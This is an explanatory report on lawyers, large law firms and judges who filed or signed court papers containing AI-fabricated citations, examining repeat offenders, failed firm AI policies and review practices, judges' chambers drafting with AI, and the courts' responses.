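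### How much to believe

Lawyers offer these explanations to a judge who is deciding whether to punish them. Claiming ignorance is particularly useful because some sanctions, including those in *Mata*, require a finding of bad faith. Blaming a paralegal helps for the same reason.

Courts have found some of the explanations false, so sorting cases by a lawyer's first explanation can misclassify them. The New York lawyer Innocent Chinweze first admitted using Microsoft Copilot, then said that hackers had altered his filing and offered to bring an expert to prove it. After the lunch break he said again that he had used Copilot. A Louisiana lawyer blamed Westlaw Precision until the judge asked for the research history. She had relied on work by a suspended lawyer, had only assumed that it came from Westlaw, and didn't know what tool the other lawyer had used.

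A judge's disbelief can also be weak evidence of what a lawyer knew. Kathleen Wilson, a solo practitioner who drafted the plaintiff's brief in the Mississippi case, said she hadn't known that AI could invent cases, or even what a hallucinated case was. Aycock didn't believe her, mainly because so many incidents had occurred around the country that the risks were well established. She concluded that Wilson "knew, or reasonably should have known". This is a reasonable standard for lawyers, but Aycock inferred what Wilson knew from the amount of publicity, so her conclusion can't be used to show that the publicity reached Wilson. Aycock also ordered Wilson to take a course on AI, noting that of the lawyers who had misused AI in the case, only Wilson had never attended one.

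The evidence about what the drafter on the other side, Kathryn Williams, knew is much better. She had been told to verify the software's output, by her own firm among others, but hadn't done so. The firm, where she was a partner, had adopted an AI policy in 2025 that required verification, and most of the training courses she attended that year had covered AI. She said at the hearing that the software was built for the states where her firm usually practiced, which didn't include Mississippi, and then changed her account when the judge expressed concern.

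Lawyers are sometimes less guarded outside court. The Hawaii lawyer, whose sanction was only $100, told 404 Media that nearly every lawyer uses AI to some degree and that it's a problem only if they get caught. The lawyer said other local lawyers had been sanctioned too, but a news outlet had happened to pick up this case, and an opposing attorney had just brought it up in court. The lawyer had an interest in making the conduct sound normal, but this is still a different lesson from the one Willison hoped people would take from the publicity.

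### Lawyers who did it again

Repeat filings are better evidence than lawyers' explanations because they show what a lawyer did after a warning. Ignorance can explain a first fabricated citation, but it can't easily explain another filed after a judge has held a hearing about an earlier one.

Five lawyers, all in solo or small practices, appear more than once in Pfefferkorn's sample and account for 12 of its 114 cases. Courts faulted one of them, the Illinois family lawyer William Panichi, in four cases within 30 days in 2025. In July he told an appeals court that if he could keep practicing there, "I'm not going to do it again". Two more sanctions followed in August. But those are the dates of the rulings, and he may have filed the other briefs before the first ruling. If so, he repeated the mistake before anyone caught him, and the four cases are weak evidence of how he responded to being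 caught.

Wilson knew about hallucinations by March 2026 at the latest. She had apologized to Aycock on January 20. On March 16 and 18, she filed two documents in a Louisiana bankruptcy court that cited nonexistent cases and statutes, and she again admitted that she hadn't verified what the AI produced.

In a New York trademark dispute over stolen toys, the defendant's lawyer put false citations in both his response to the order to show cause and a new brief. He defended himself by saying that "only" 14 of 60 cases were hallucinations, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*. The judge entered a default judgment against his client, as Mealey's *Judge Defaults Trademark Defendant For Counsel's Repeated Citations To Fake Cases* reported in February 2026. The same month, an Ohio judge sanctioned two lawyers for repeated false citations and called it the worst Rule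 11 violation he had seen in 46 years on the bench, according to Perez (2026) in *'Almost At A Loss For Words'*.

The best-documented case of a lawyer repeating the error is *Laurie Ibach and Mark Stewart v. Bruce Stewart* (McCool, 2026), an Alabama Supreme Court opinion in a family dispute over two trusts. W. Perry Hall, the lawyer for the grandchildren who were suing, had filed an opening brief full of nonexistent cases and invented quotations. The other side listed them in its response. Hall addressed the problem only in a footnote to his reply brief, where he admitted misquoting two law journal articles, blamed his first use of an AI research tool, and promised, "The mistake will not recur." In the next sentence of the footnote, he cited two cases that don't exist.

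One of them, *Ex parte United Services Automobile Association*, was among the cases the other side had just told Hall it couldn't find, and he cited it four times in the reply. He hardly needed general knowledge about AI to catch the error, since he had written notice about that particular case and only had to look it up. At a hearing in February 2026 he admitted everything, apologized and accepted that he deserved sanctions. The court dismissed his clients' appeal, ordered him to pay $17,200 in fees, and barred him from filing anything else there unless another lawyer also signs.

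Justice Cook, concurring, found it hard to imagine how the footnote could have come about "absent, perhaps, using AI to craft the apology for having used AI". This is a guess, but it would explain the sequence. Hall could have been sincerely sorry and still have produced the reply the same way as the opening brief, without having to open the cases before filing it.

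## Why did large law firms with AI policies file them too?

Large law firms have more staff and money for checking citations than solo lawyers do, and some wrote rules about AI as soon as *Mata* became news. In June 2023, the month of Castel's ruling, Butler Snow's general counsel emailed all the firm's lawyers to warn that a language model's output could look well researched and be "wholly inaccurate". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's *Sanctions Order* (2025), the same email required lawyers to get written permission before using such tools for research and to check the results fully. Gordon Rees (2025) told another Alabama court that it had also adopted an AI policy that June. The timing suggests that news of *Mata*, or at least the wider talk about ChatGPT, reached the people who write these firms' rules within weeks. Lawyers at both firms still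 filed fabricated citations two years later.

Court orders and the firms' own filings document six episodes from 2025 and 2026 closely enough to show where the checking broke down.

| Firm and case | Safeguard in place | Where it failed | Who found the errors | What the firm changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan & Morgan, *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025) | Training on the firm's own AI tool | The drafter verified nothing, and two co-signers never saw the motion | Opposing lawyers | Firm-wide warning, click box in the tool |
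| K&L Gates and Ellis George, *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025) | None described in the order | Neither firm checked an outline made with AI | The court's special master | Not described in the order |
| Butler Snow, *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025) | Policy requiring permission and full checks | A partner ignored it, and nobody checked his additions | Opposing lawyers | Check of every citation before filing, more training |
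| Latham & Watkins, *Concord v. Anthropic* (2025) | Manual citation check | The checkers missed a wrong title and wrong authors | Opposing lawyers | Extra levels of review |
| Gordon Rees, Jackson Hospital bankruptcy (2025) | Policy requiring verification | The lawyer didn't verify, then denied using AI | Opposing lawyers and the judge | Mandatory citation check, more training |
| Sullivan & Cromwell, Prince Global Holdings (2026) | Tracked training, written policy, separate citation review | Someone broke the policy, and the review missed the errors | Opposing lawyers | Re-review of the case's filings, with further steps under consideration |

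### Sullivan & Cromwell

Of the six, Sullivan & Cromwell described the most elaborate safeguards. It is one of the oldest and most prestigious firms in the country, and it advises OpenAI on the "safe and ethical deployment" of AI, as Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These* (2026) pointed out. Its clients were liquidators whom authorities in the British Virgin Islands had put in charge of companies in the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. American prosecutors have charged the group's founder with running a global scam operation. On April 9, 2026, the firm filed an emergency motion asking a New York bankruptcy court to help the liquidators trace assets. The bankruptcy case had begun the day before, according to The Star's *AI ‘hallucinations’ created errors in court filing, top law firm says*.

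Nine days later, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) told Chief Judge Martin Glenn in a letter that the motion contained hallucinations. Andrew Dietderich, the partner who signed it, attached a schedule correcting 21 paragraphs of the motion and 21 more in five other papers. Most of the corrections to the motion concern real authorities. The firm had given the wrong volume, page or year for some decisions and had quoted words that the courts never wrote. Looking up the case names would have caught few of these errors.

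Dietderich attributed some of the motion's errors to AI and some wholly or partly to people. He called the errors in the other papers non-substantive or clerical and did not believe AI had caused them. But AI may have caused some of them. One declaration cited a real United Nations report and a real Amnesty International report under subtitles that the schedule replaces. A tired person can garble a subtitle, but an AI tool also gave a real source an invented title in the Latham case. Dietderich named neither the tool nor the drafter, so outsiders can't tell whether a person or AI got the subtitles wrong.

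Much of Dietderich's letter describes the firm's safeguards. Lawyers must finish two training modules before they get access to generative AI, and the firm tracks who has finished. The training tells them to "trust nothing and verify everything" and covers what happened to lawyers in earlier AI cases. The firm's office manual also requires lawyers to check every citation from an AI program. Dietderich wrote that someone had not followed these rules, but he didn't say whether that person had taken the training. Anyone who used a public chatbot instead of the firm's own tools could have skipped it.

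The firm also reviews all citations, whatever their source, but this second safeguard failed too. Dietderich did not explain who did the review or whether they opened the cases. Joe Patrice of Above the Law suspects that people edit with "a slightly lighter red pen" when a machine wrote the draft. This is plausible, but he concedes that nobody outside the firm knows how much of the drafting it had automated. The reviewers may instead have had too little time, since the motion was filed a day after the case opened.

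Boies Schiller Flexner, which represented the Prince Group, flagged some of the errors in a public filing. Dietderich learned of the problem on a Thursday evening, and by Saturday afternoon his firm had rechecked its filings and sent the judge 42 corrections. It could find the errors in less than two days once someone had a reason to look. The mistake apparently did little damage to the clients' case. Glenn let the clients start gathering information in the United States on April 22, and in June he indicated that he would recognize the foreign proceeding, according to Law360's *Prince Global Holdings Limited and Paul Pretlove* (2026).

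### Rules without inspection

Under Butler Snow's policy, a lawyer who wanted to use ChatGPT for research had to ask the head of the practice group. William Lunsford, who led the group that defended Alabama's prison officials, told Judge Anna Manasco that he had never received such a request. His deputy, Matthew Reeves, had nonetheless used ChatGPT at work for background on witnesses and prison policies, so the lack of requests did not show that nobody was using it. In May 2025 Reeves asked ChatGPT for case law on two routine points about the exchange of evidence before trial. He put the results into two motions without verifying any of them, and five citations were bad. Reeves admitted that he had known about the policy.

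Butler Snow didn't lack resources. Ralph Artigliere, a retired judge, notes in *When AI Policies Fail* (2025) that the client had paid the firm more than $40 million since 2020. Reeves also had access to Westlaw.

Gordon Rees likewise left verification to the person using the tool. On July 30, 2025, it reissued its policy with more emphasis on checking AI output. The day before, Cassie D. Preston, a lawyer in the firm's Atlanta office, had filed a motion with invented quotations and at least one citation to a source that did not exist, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Middle District of Alabama's *Memorandum Opinion and Order Regarding Sanctions Against Cassie D. Preston* (2025). The people revising the policy did not know this. Gordon Rees later told the court that following the policy would have prevented the problem, which is true, but the firm had no way to detect when someone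 didn't follow it.

Sullivan & Cromwell came closer to inspection, since it verified that lawyers had finished their training, but finishing a course doesn't show that a lawyer checked a brief.

Lawyers can also misunderstand a tool they have been trained to use. Morgan & Morgan, a personal-injury firm, ranks 42nd in the country by head count, according to the ABA Journal's *No. 42 law firm by head count sanctioned over fake case citations*. It gave its lawyers an in-house AI tool in November 2024 and trained them to use it. Two months later Rudwin Ayala, a lawyer with 15 years' experience, uploaded a draft motion and asked the tool to "add more case law". The motion filed in court cited nine cases, eight of which did not exist. His supervisor explained in Morgan (2025), *Declaration of T. Michael Morgan in Response to Order to Show Cause*, that Ayala had mistakenly thought the tool could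 research and draft briefs on its own. The firm has since added a box that lawyers must click at the start of each session to acknowledge the tool's limits. Lawyers now see the warning closer to when they use the tool than they would in a course, but they can still click the box without checking the tool's output.

### Several reviewers, no verification

William Cranford wrote the first drafts of Butler Snow's two motions and sent them to Reeves, who added the citations and sent them back. Cranford checked the additions for typing and grammar errors. He told Manasco that he did not normally check citations from his supervisors. Lunsford didn't read one of the motions. He skimmed the other, looking mainly at the facts and headings because Reeves had already reviewed it, and replied within about fifteen minutes that he had no changes. Cranford then filed both motions with all three men's names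 on them.

Lunsford said the group had a mutual understanding that whoever added a citation had checked it, and that he and Reeves usually took citations from earlier briefs in similar cases. As long as they did, a junior lawyer could reasonably trust the citations in a draft they returned. Once Reeves began getting citations from ChatGPT, the understanding was no longer a safeguard, and Cranford could not tell from the page that the source had changed. Manasco found that all three had shown disregard for the truth of their filings "tantamount to bad faith". She publicly reprimanded them, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar.

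In *Lacey*, Trent Copeland of Ellis George used several AI tools to make an outline and sent it to K&L Gates, where lawyers worked it into a ten-page brief. He didn't tell them how he had made it, and they didn't ask. According to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025), apparently nobody at either firm checked the research. Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed as special master to manage a dispute over evidence, found that about nine of the 27 citations were wrong and that at least two of the authorities did not exist. He called the episode "a collective debacle", struck the brief and ordered the firms to pay $31,100.

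Morgan & Morgan's motion carried three electronic signatures, but only Ayala had seen it. Judge Kelly Rankin noted in the U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming's *Order on Sanctions and Other Disciplinary Action* (2025) that a co-signer could have spotted something odd without looking up any cases, because the invented citations had no page references for the points they supported and gave only a year where the standard format requires a full date. He fined Ayala $3,000 and removed him from the case, and fined the co-signers, Morgan and the local lawyer, $1,000 each.

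A firm that catches an opponent's errors can still miss an allied firm's. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* reports that earlier in 2026, Boies Schiller had apologized to a federal judge in Washington because its lawyers failed to notice that a lawyer at another firm on its side of an Amazon case had used AI. Mistakes may be easier to find in an opponent's brief because a lawyer reads it hoping to find them.

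### Deadlines and formatting

Urgency probably contributed at Sullivan & Cromwell, though Dietderich didn't offer it as an excuse. The evidence of urgency at the other firms is weaker. Reeves sent his changes to one of the Butler Snow motions at about 2:45 on a Sunday morning, which suggests he was under pressure. But Cranford didn't file it until Monday afternoon, more than a day and a half later, and that motion contained only one of the five bad citations. There was time to check the citations, but nobody in the group thought that was their job.

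Latham & Watkins made a different kind of mistake, because its lawyers did check. The firm was defending Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, against music publishers accusing it of copyright infringement. A witness for Anthropic relied on an academic article about sampling. Ivana Dukanovic, a Latham lawyer, described the error to the court in Dukanovic (2025), *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365*. A colleague had found the article through Google, and Dukanovic had given Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link, but the wrong title and authors.

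Latham's reviewers then opened the link, confirmed that the article supported the witness and corrected the volume and page numbers. They missed the wrong title and authors, as well as smaller wording errors that Claude had introduced in two other references. They probably considered the source verified because a person had found it, and saw formatting as a clerical step. A rule that lawyers must check AI research might not have helped, because no one had used AI for research.

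The publishers' lawyer raised the error at a hearing on May 13, 2025. Dukanovic called it "an honest citation mistake and not a fabrication of authority", and the article does exist. Concord Music (2025) replied that her account couldn't establish how the witness had prepared her testimony, and that the article mentions margins of error from 10% to 50% rather than the 25% she proposed. The second complaint is fairly weak, since 25% falls within that range. Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen still took the matter seriously and saw "a world of a difference between a missed citation and hallucination generated by AI", Fortune (2025) reported.

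### Warnings that reached the wrong people

Three of the firms received a warning and didn't act on it properly. Walmart's lawyers pointed to the likely use of AI in Morgan & Morgan's motion on January 29, 2025. Ayala apparently didn't realize that anything was wrong until Rankin issued an order to show cause eight days later. (In *Mata*, LoDuca had forwarded a similar warning without reading it.)

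When Wilner emailed K&L Gates that he couldn't confirm two authorities, its lawyers removed them within hours and resubmitted the brief with about half a dozen other AI errors still in it. An associate thanked him for catching mistakes "inadvertently included". Wilner learned that AI was involved only after he demanded a fuller explanation. He thought that resubmitting the brief this way was perhaps the most egregious thing the lawyers had done.

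Preston had the most warning. On August 21, 2025, a lender and the bankrupt hospital each filed a list of the faulty citations in her motion. Five days later, less than ninety minutes before the hearing, she filed two more papers with further errors and repeated one of the fabricated quotations. She told the judge that nobody had used generative AI. He offered a recess and encouraged her to call the firm's management. She didn't call, and management found out only when he issued his order on August 28.

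Each time, the warning went to the lawyers who had filed the paper, and they had the most to lose by admitting what had happened. If opponents' accusations of fabrication had also gone to the firm's general counsel, someone with less at stake could have checked the cited cases.

### Were the policies only for show?

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained why an organization's formal rules often have little to do with its daily work. Organizations adopt many rules because outsiders expect a respectable organization to have them. Following these rules closely can interfere with the work, so organizations keep the two separate, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. They inspect the work lightly and assume that their professionals are acting competently and in good faith. This can happen even when managers sincerely believe in the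 rules.

A policy protected firms in court even when it failed to prevent the error. Rule 11 normally makes a firm share responsibility for its lawyers' violations. Judge Manasco decided that the rule didn't cover the motions before her, and she released Butler Snow without a sanction because it had "acted reasonably in its efforts to prevent this misconduct". Judge Rankin took no action against Morgan & Morgan, partly because its training and new click box resembled what he would have ordered. Three months after Manasco's ruling, Gordon Rees recounted Butler Snow's release at length in its own defense. Gordon Rees had also paid its opponents' legal fees of $55,721.20, and the judge in that case imposed no further sanction on the firm, provided it carried out more training.

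These decisions are defensible, since no firm can watch every lawyer and courts want firms to have policies. But they give firms a reason to write a policy and run a training course even if neither changes how their lawyers prepare briefs.

The record also includes examples of light inspection and trust in colleagues. Lunsford relied on Reeves, and Morgan relied on Ayala because Ayala was experienced and no "red flag" had come up in his work.

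Latham fits the theory least well, because its reviewers did the check and missed something, which is ordinary human error. Sullivan & Cromwell fits only partly, because it controlled access to its AI tools and says its citation review took place. Unless that review was a formality, its failure looks more like Latham's. *Lacey* can't be used to test the theory, because Wilner's order doesn't describe either firm's rules. Ayala's misunderstanding of the tool suggests bad training more than a rule that everyone quietly ignored.

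Decoupling explains the cases at Butler Snow and Gordon Rees well, and the others less well or not at all. Both firms now require a check of every citation before filing, whether or not anyone used AI, which should help when lawyers don't disclose that they used it. Decoupling also suggests that the new rule will go unfollowed, as the old one did, unless someone notices when a brief is filed unchecked. Even that may not be enough, because Sullivan & Cromwell already had a general citation review in April 2026.

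### How rare are large firms in the record?

These are six episodes among more than two thousand. Only seven of the 129 firms and offices in Pfefferkorn's sample had more than 100 lawyers. Large firms file many briefs, often against opponents who can afford to look up every citation. If their lawyers were regularly filing unchecked AI output, more of them would probably have been caught.

One explanation is that the safeguards mostly work. The best-looking evidence comes from Butler Snow, which paid another firm, Morgan Lewis, to check filings by the five lawyers whose names had appeared on the two motions. Twenty-eight lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings from Alabama's federal courts and the appeals court above them, and found no other fabrications. This is reassuring about those five lawyers, but it is little evidence of how well the firm catches AI errors. All five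 swore that they had never otherwise used a public chatbot to find citations for a court, so most of the 2,400 probably didn't come from AI. Gordon Rees checked Preston's other filings and found only one other problem, in a Georgia state court, which management already knew about. Neither firm reported checking a random sample of filings by lawyers who weren't under suspicion.

The other explanation is that large firms often correct their errors quietly. Lawyers who face each other regularly have reasons to settle mistakes with a phone call, and Latham's lawyers plainly expected one. According to Law360's *Did AI Co. Anthropic's Expert Cite AI-Hallucinated Study?*, Dukanovic complained that the publishers could have raised the mistake when they first found it, and her colleague Sarang Damle accused them of "sandbagging". If an opponent accepts an apology and a corrected brief, and no judge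 writes about it, Charlotin has nothing to list. K&L Gates nearly did this in *Lacey*. If the two authorities that Wilner queried had been the only bad ones, the associate's polite email might have ended the matter, and Wilner might never have learned that AI had produced them.

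## How did fabricated citations get into judges' own orders?

Judges have issued rulings with the same kinds of errors that courts sanction lawyers for. In some cases, the judge's own staff drafted the ruling with AI. In others, a lawyer for one of the parties drafted it and the judge signed it.

### Drafts from the judge's staff

A federal judge's small staff, known as chambers, includes law clerks (usually recent graduates) and sometimes student interns. They research cases and draft rulings. In July 2025 two federal judges withdrew rulings that someone in their chambers had prepared with AI.

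On June 30, Julien Neals, a judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a suit by investors in the drug company CorMedix. Three weeks later the company's lawyer wrote to him about errors in the opinion. The opinion misquoted the defendants, quoted passages that did not appear in the cited decisions, and got the outcomes of some cases backward, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. Neals withdrew the opinion the day after the lawyer wrote. In late August he issued a corrected one, again refusing to dismiss the suit, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*.

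The other judge was Henry Wingate of Mississippi. On July 20 he temporarily blocked a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programs in public schools. His order named plaintiffs and defendants who weren't parties to the case, misquoted state law, and referred to four people who don't appear in the case. The state's lawyers pointed out the errors, and Wingate replaced the order with a corrected one that, according to the committee, he backdated.

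The committee's lists of errors include no invented cases. Catching the errors required reading the cited decisions in one case and the case file in the other.

At first neither judge mentioned AI. Neals wrote in a footnote to his August opinion that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft". On August 1 Wingate called the mistakes "clerical" and declined to explain them. An anonymous source had told reporters about AI use in Neals's chambers, but neither judge confirmed that his own chambers had used AI until October, after Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Judiciary Committee, wrote to them.

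Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. He had banned generative AI for research and drafting, but had told his staff about the ban only in conversation. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to pull together information from the public case file. He said that by calling the order's errors "clerical," he had meant a failure to confirm certain facts, not a mistake in the core legal reasoning. The term understates the errors, which included misquoting state law.

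Both judges said that drafts in their chambers normally go through several levels of review, including citation-checking software, but that these early drafts were docketed by mistake before that review took place. This is plausible, since almost any review should have caught the references to people who weren't in the case. But neither judge said who had docketed the draft or whether he had read it himself. Their two letters, written a day apart to the same official, also share whole sentences, and each judge called his ruling "a draft that should have never been docketed". The letters probably had a common template or editor, so they shouldn't count as two independent accounts.

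Both judges also removed the faulty rulings from the public docket so that nobody would cite them later. Grassley asked them to restore the rulings, but Wingate refused, according to Route Fifty's *Federal judge in Mississippi admits staff used AI to draft inaccurate order* (2025), although a copy survives as an exhibit to a motion in the case. Leaving the rulings up with a clear "withdrawn" label would have met the judges' concern and let other chambers see exactly what had gone wrong.

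### Orders that a lawyer wrote

In many trial courts, the judge decides a question and then asks one side's lawyer to draft the ruling, called a proposed order. Once the judge signs it, it has the same force as an order the judge wrote. Busy courts depend on this practice, but it means a judge can sign an order containing a citation that nobody has checked.

In *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals heard an appeal from a woman who had asked a trial court to reopen her divorce. She said her husband had announced the suit in a published notice without trying hard enough to find her. The trial court turned her down in an order citing two cases that don't exist. The husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, had apparently written the order, and she had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing. When the wife pointed out the fake cases on appeal, Lynch didn't address them, and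 11 of the 15 citations in her own brief were invented or irrelevant. Lynch cited one of the invented cases to support a request that the wife pay her fees.

Appeals courts normally presume that a trial judge followed the law, particularly when they have no transcript of the hearing, as in this case. The court held that two nonexistent cases in the order were enough to overcome that presumption. It threw out the order, told the trial court to hold a new hearing, and fined Lynch $2,500, the maximum allowed. It made no finding about who had put the fake cases into the order, and could only speculate that Lynch had used AI.

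That decision came out on June 30, 2025, the same day as Neals's faulty opinion, and contained a direct warning to Georgia's trial judges about proposed orders. Ten weeks later, on September 12, a Clayton County judge signed another proposed order that contained fabricated citations.

Hannah Payne, who was sentenced to life plus 13 years in a murder case, had asked for a new trial. The prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, used AI to draft her briefs and the proposed order denying the request, and verified none of the citations it produced. The Georgia Supreme Court's opinion, *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (FindLaw), describes nine citations in the order the judge signed that either don't exist or don't support the point. Leslie later identified twelve more bad citations in her trial-court briefing.

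When the justices first asked her about the order, Leslie said she had prepared one but "that order was revised". Her draft was 37 pages long and the judge's order was 33, according to Law & Crime, so someone in the trial court may have edited it without removing the fake cases.

In May 2026 the Supreme Court threw out the order and told the trial court to write a new one without help from either side's lawyers. It suspended Leslie from practicing before it for six months and admonished the district attorney's office. Two justices dissented from the admonishment because the district attorney had already apologized and disciplined Leslie. The district attorney had also promised to extend the office's internet and social media policies to cover AI, which suggests the office had no specific AI policy nearly three years after *Mata*. The court "strongly encourage[d]" trial judges to review proposed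 orders carefully but did not require anything new of them.

*Appeals Panel Flags AI Concerns As It Reverses Lower Court* (Elletson, 2026) reports that five weeks later the Georgia Court of Appeals reversed another order, in suits by Black former school principals who alleged race discrimination. The plaintiffs' lawyer had drafted the order, which misquoted cases, ignored binding Georgia precedent and relied on at least one hallucinated case. According to Berman's *Trial Court’s Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*, the court found it "regrettable that the trial court failed to identify any of these errors" and wrote that it had to remind lawyers and lower courts of their duties "yet again". The trial judge had almost certainly signed the order before *Payne* came out, so this isn't evidence that judges ignored *Payne*.

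### The dog-custody case

Judges and others trust a citation more once it appears in an official document. The California Court of Appeal's *In re the Domestic Partnership of Torres Campos and Munoz* (2026) traces one invented case that at least five people handled.

Joan Torres wanted shared custody of a dog named Kyra after he and Leslie Munoz separated. A paralegal friend sent Munoz a Reddit article by the blogger Sassafras Patterdale. It described *Marriage of Twigg*, supposedly a 1984 California Supreme Court decision, as a landmark on emotional well-being in custody disputes. No such case exists, and it is unknown whether the blogger got it from AI. Munoz cited it in a sworn declaration. Her cousin Roxanne Bonar, who represented her for free, cited it in a letter to the other side and gave a false citation for a second case, *Marriage of Teegarden*.

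After a hearing in September 2024, the court commissioner ruled against Torres and told Torres's lawyer to write up the order. She copied both fake citations into it without looking them up, although they supported the other side, and the commissioner signed it.

Torres's side noticed the problem only in 2025, while trying to revive an appeal that the court had dismissed because he hadn't filed a brief. Bonar called the accusation baseless. She supplied a decision date and two more citations for *Twigg*, all also invented, and accused Torres's lawyer of failing to do basic research. She later told the court that she had assumed citations in the official record "had already been vetted". At oral argument she conceded that some of the false information may have come from AI.

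The appeals court held that a judge who materially relies on fictional cases abuses the court's discretion. It still left the order in place, mainly because Torres's own lawyer had drafted it and raised no objection at the time. It fined Bonar $5,000. The wife in *Shahid* did get a new hearing, in large part because the other side's lawyer had drafted that order.

Mixon (2026), a managing attorney at another district of the same appeals court, calls what happened to *Twigg* "citation laundering" in a paper of that name. Mixon argues that each document made the case look more thoroughly checked, because each new reader assumed the previous one had verified it. Butler Snow's lawyers relied on a similar assumption, but a judge's signature makes that assumption much more tempting. Few lawyers expect to have to check whether the cases in a court order are real.

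### Quebec and Andhra Pradesh

Decision-makers in other countries have used AI themselves. In Quebec, a care-home operator claimed about $1.2 million in unpaid compensation from the public health service. An arbitrator, a private decision-maker whose ruling binds the parties much as a judgment would, dismissed the claim in August 2025 because the operator had missed a contractual deadline. Every legal citation in his ruling was a hallucination, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026).

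A Quebec court can't overturn an award just because the arbitrator got the law wrong. Even a "surprising, or even legally tenuous" decision stands, the Quebec Superior Court explained in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). The judge had to find a procedural fault, and he found that the arbitrator, by relying on AI and invented authorities, had improperly handed over part of his job of deciding the case. The court annulled the award in April 2026 and ordered the appointment of a new arbitrator, Fasken reports. Mayer Brown calls it the first publicly reported annulment of its kind.

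Indian courts disagreed about a similar lapse. A trial judge in Andhra Pradesh cited four nonexistent precedents in an August 2025 order and explained that it was the judge's first time using an AI tool to draft one, according to ApniLaw. The state's High Court warned about fake precedents but upheld the order on its merits, according to SCC Online's *AI-generated fake precedents*. But in February 2026 the Supreme Court observed that relying on fake precedents may be misconduct and not merely a legal error, according to LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Flags Trial Court Citing “AI-Generated Fake Judgments”, Terms It Misconduct*.

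The High Court's approach has some appeal, since a fake citation doesn't make the result wrong, and Neals reached the same result twice. But the losing party can't tell whether the judge would have decided the same way on real law, and an appeals court can't easily tell either.

### What the courts changed

Neals put his ban in writing and added to his review process. The written ban probably won't achieve much by itself, because the intern had already broken the spoken one and the law school's strict rule against using generative AI in internships. Neals acknowledges that the ban also doesn't cover ordinary research tools with built-in AI, because his staff can't avoid them. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that other judges and some law professors disliked the ban because they believed courts have more to gain from adopting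 the technology.

Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches him. His staff must also print every cited case from Westlaw and attach the printouts to the final draft. The printing rule is the more promising remedy for fabricated citations, because nobody can print a case that doesn't exist, and a missing printout is easy to notice. It would have done little about the order's references to plaintiffs and defendants who weren't in the case. A second clerk might have caught those, but the original problem in both chambers was a draft that skipped review, and another review helps only if drafts can't skip it too.

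Court systems have mostly issued guidance. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) sent interim guidance to all federal judges and staff on July 31, 2025, eight days after Neals and Wingate replaced or withdrew their rulings. The guidance recommends that users independently verify everything AI produces and warns against letting AI decide cases. The office calls the contents "suggestions". New York's state courts adopted an interim policy for judges and staff that October, about 18 months after setting up a committee to study the question, according to Law360's *NY State Courts Release AI Rules For Judges, Staff* (2025).

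California went further and required courts that allow generative AI to adopt policies on its use. The rule, in the Judicial Council of California's *Judicial Branch Administration* (2025), took effect on September 1, 2025. A companion standard advises judges to verify AI material that others prepare on their behalf. Mixon reads this as covering proposed orders. Six months after the standard took effect, the court in the dog case recommended that the council consider rules on AI material in proposed orders, which suggests it was less sure.

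A Georgia trial judge's *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (Emadi, 2026) requires anyone who uses AI on a brief or proposed order to certify under penalty of perjury that every citation is real and supports the point it is cited for. This might have stopped Leslie, but it would have missed Torres's lawyer, who apparently took the fake cases from the other side and may not have used AI.

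Very little is known about whether anyone complies with these measures. Neals and Wingate described no outside check on their new procedures. The administrative office told Grassley that it doesn't systematically track even what judges do about AI problems in lawyers' filings. The faulty California orders predate the state's rule, so they aren't evidence against it.

### Judges had heard the warnings

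Few people had been warned about hallucinations more than American judges. In his annual report on the federal courts for 2023, Chief Justice John Roberts described the problem and mentioned lawyers who had cited nonexistent cases. The administrative office had been alerting courts to the risks of AI since 2024. By mid-2025, judges had also written many of the rulings on Charlotin's list.

Neals called his experience "unforeseeable", but he had foreseen the main risk and banned AI. He apparently hadn't planned for an intern who ignored the ban and a draft that nobody reviewed. More news about *Mata* would not have helped Neals much, and although it might have helped the intern, the intern was already breaking two rules.

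Other judges may have known less than this suggests. A commissioner hearing family cases in San Diego in September 2024 may never have come across a hallucinated case, and federal guidance doesn't go to state courts. Judges also sign so many orders that a handful of known failures can't show that they check less carefully than lawyers do. But they do have less to lose, since Rule 11 applies to lawyers and parties, not judges, and the San Diego commissioner has since become a judge, according to Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations* (2026).

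In one California case, the judge didn't need any general awareness of AI to catch a fabricated citation, because a lawyer had already pointed it out. *H. C. v. Contreras*, a 2026 Court of Appeal decision, concerns a mother who sought a protective order for her young son against his father. After four days of evidence, the father's lawyer filed a closing brief that cited a nonexistent case, *Enrique M. v. Angelina V.*, and misstated the legal definition of abuse. The mother's lawyer promptly pointed out both errors in a reply. The judge still denied the protective order in a ruling that copied the faulty passage almost word for word, even omitting the same space after a section symbol.

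It isn't known whether the fake case came from AI, and the judge may never have read the reply. The appeals court reversed the ruling in May 2026 and sent the matter to a different judge. The mother's lawyer had told the court almost a year and a half earlier that the cited case didn't exist.

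## Do other professions repeat publicized AI errors in the same way?

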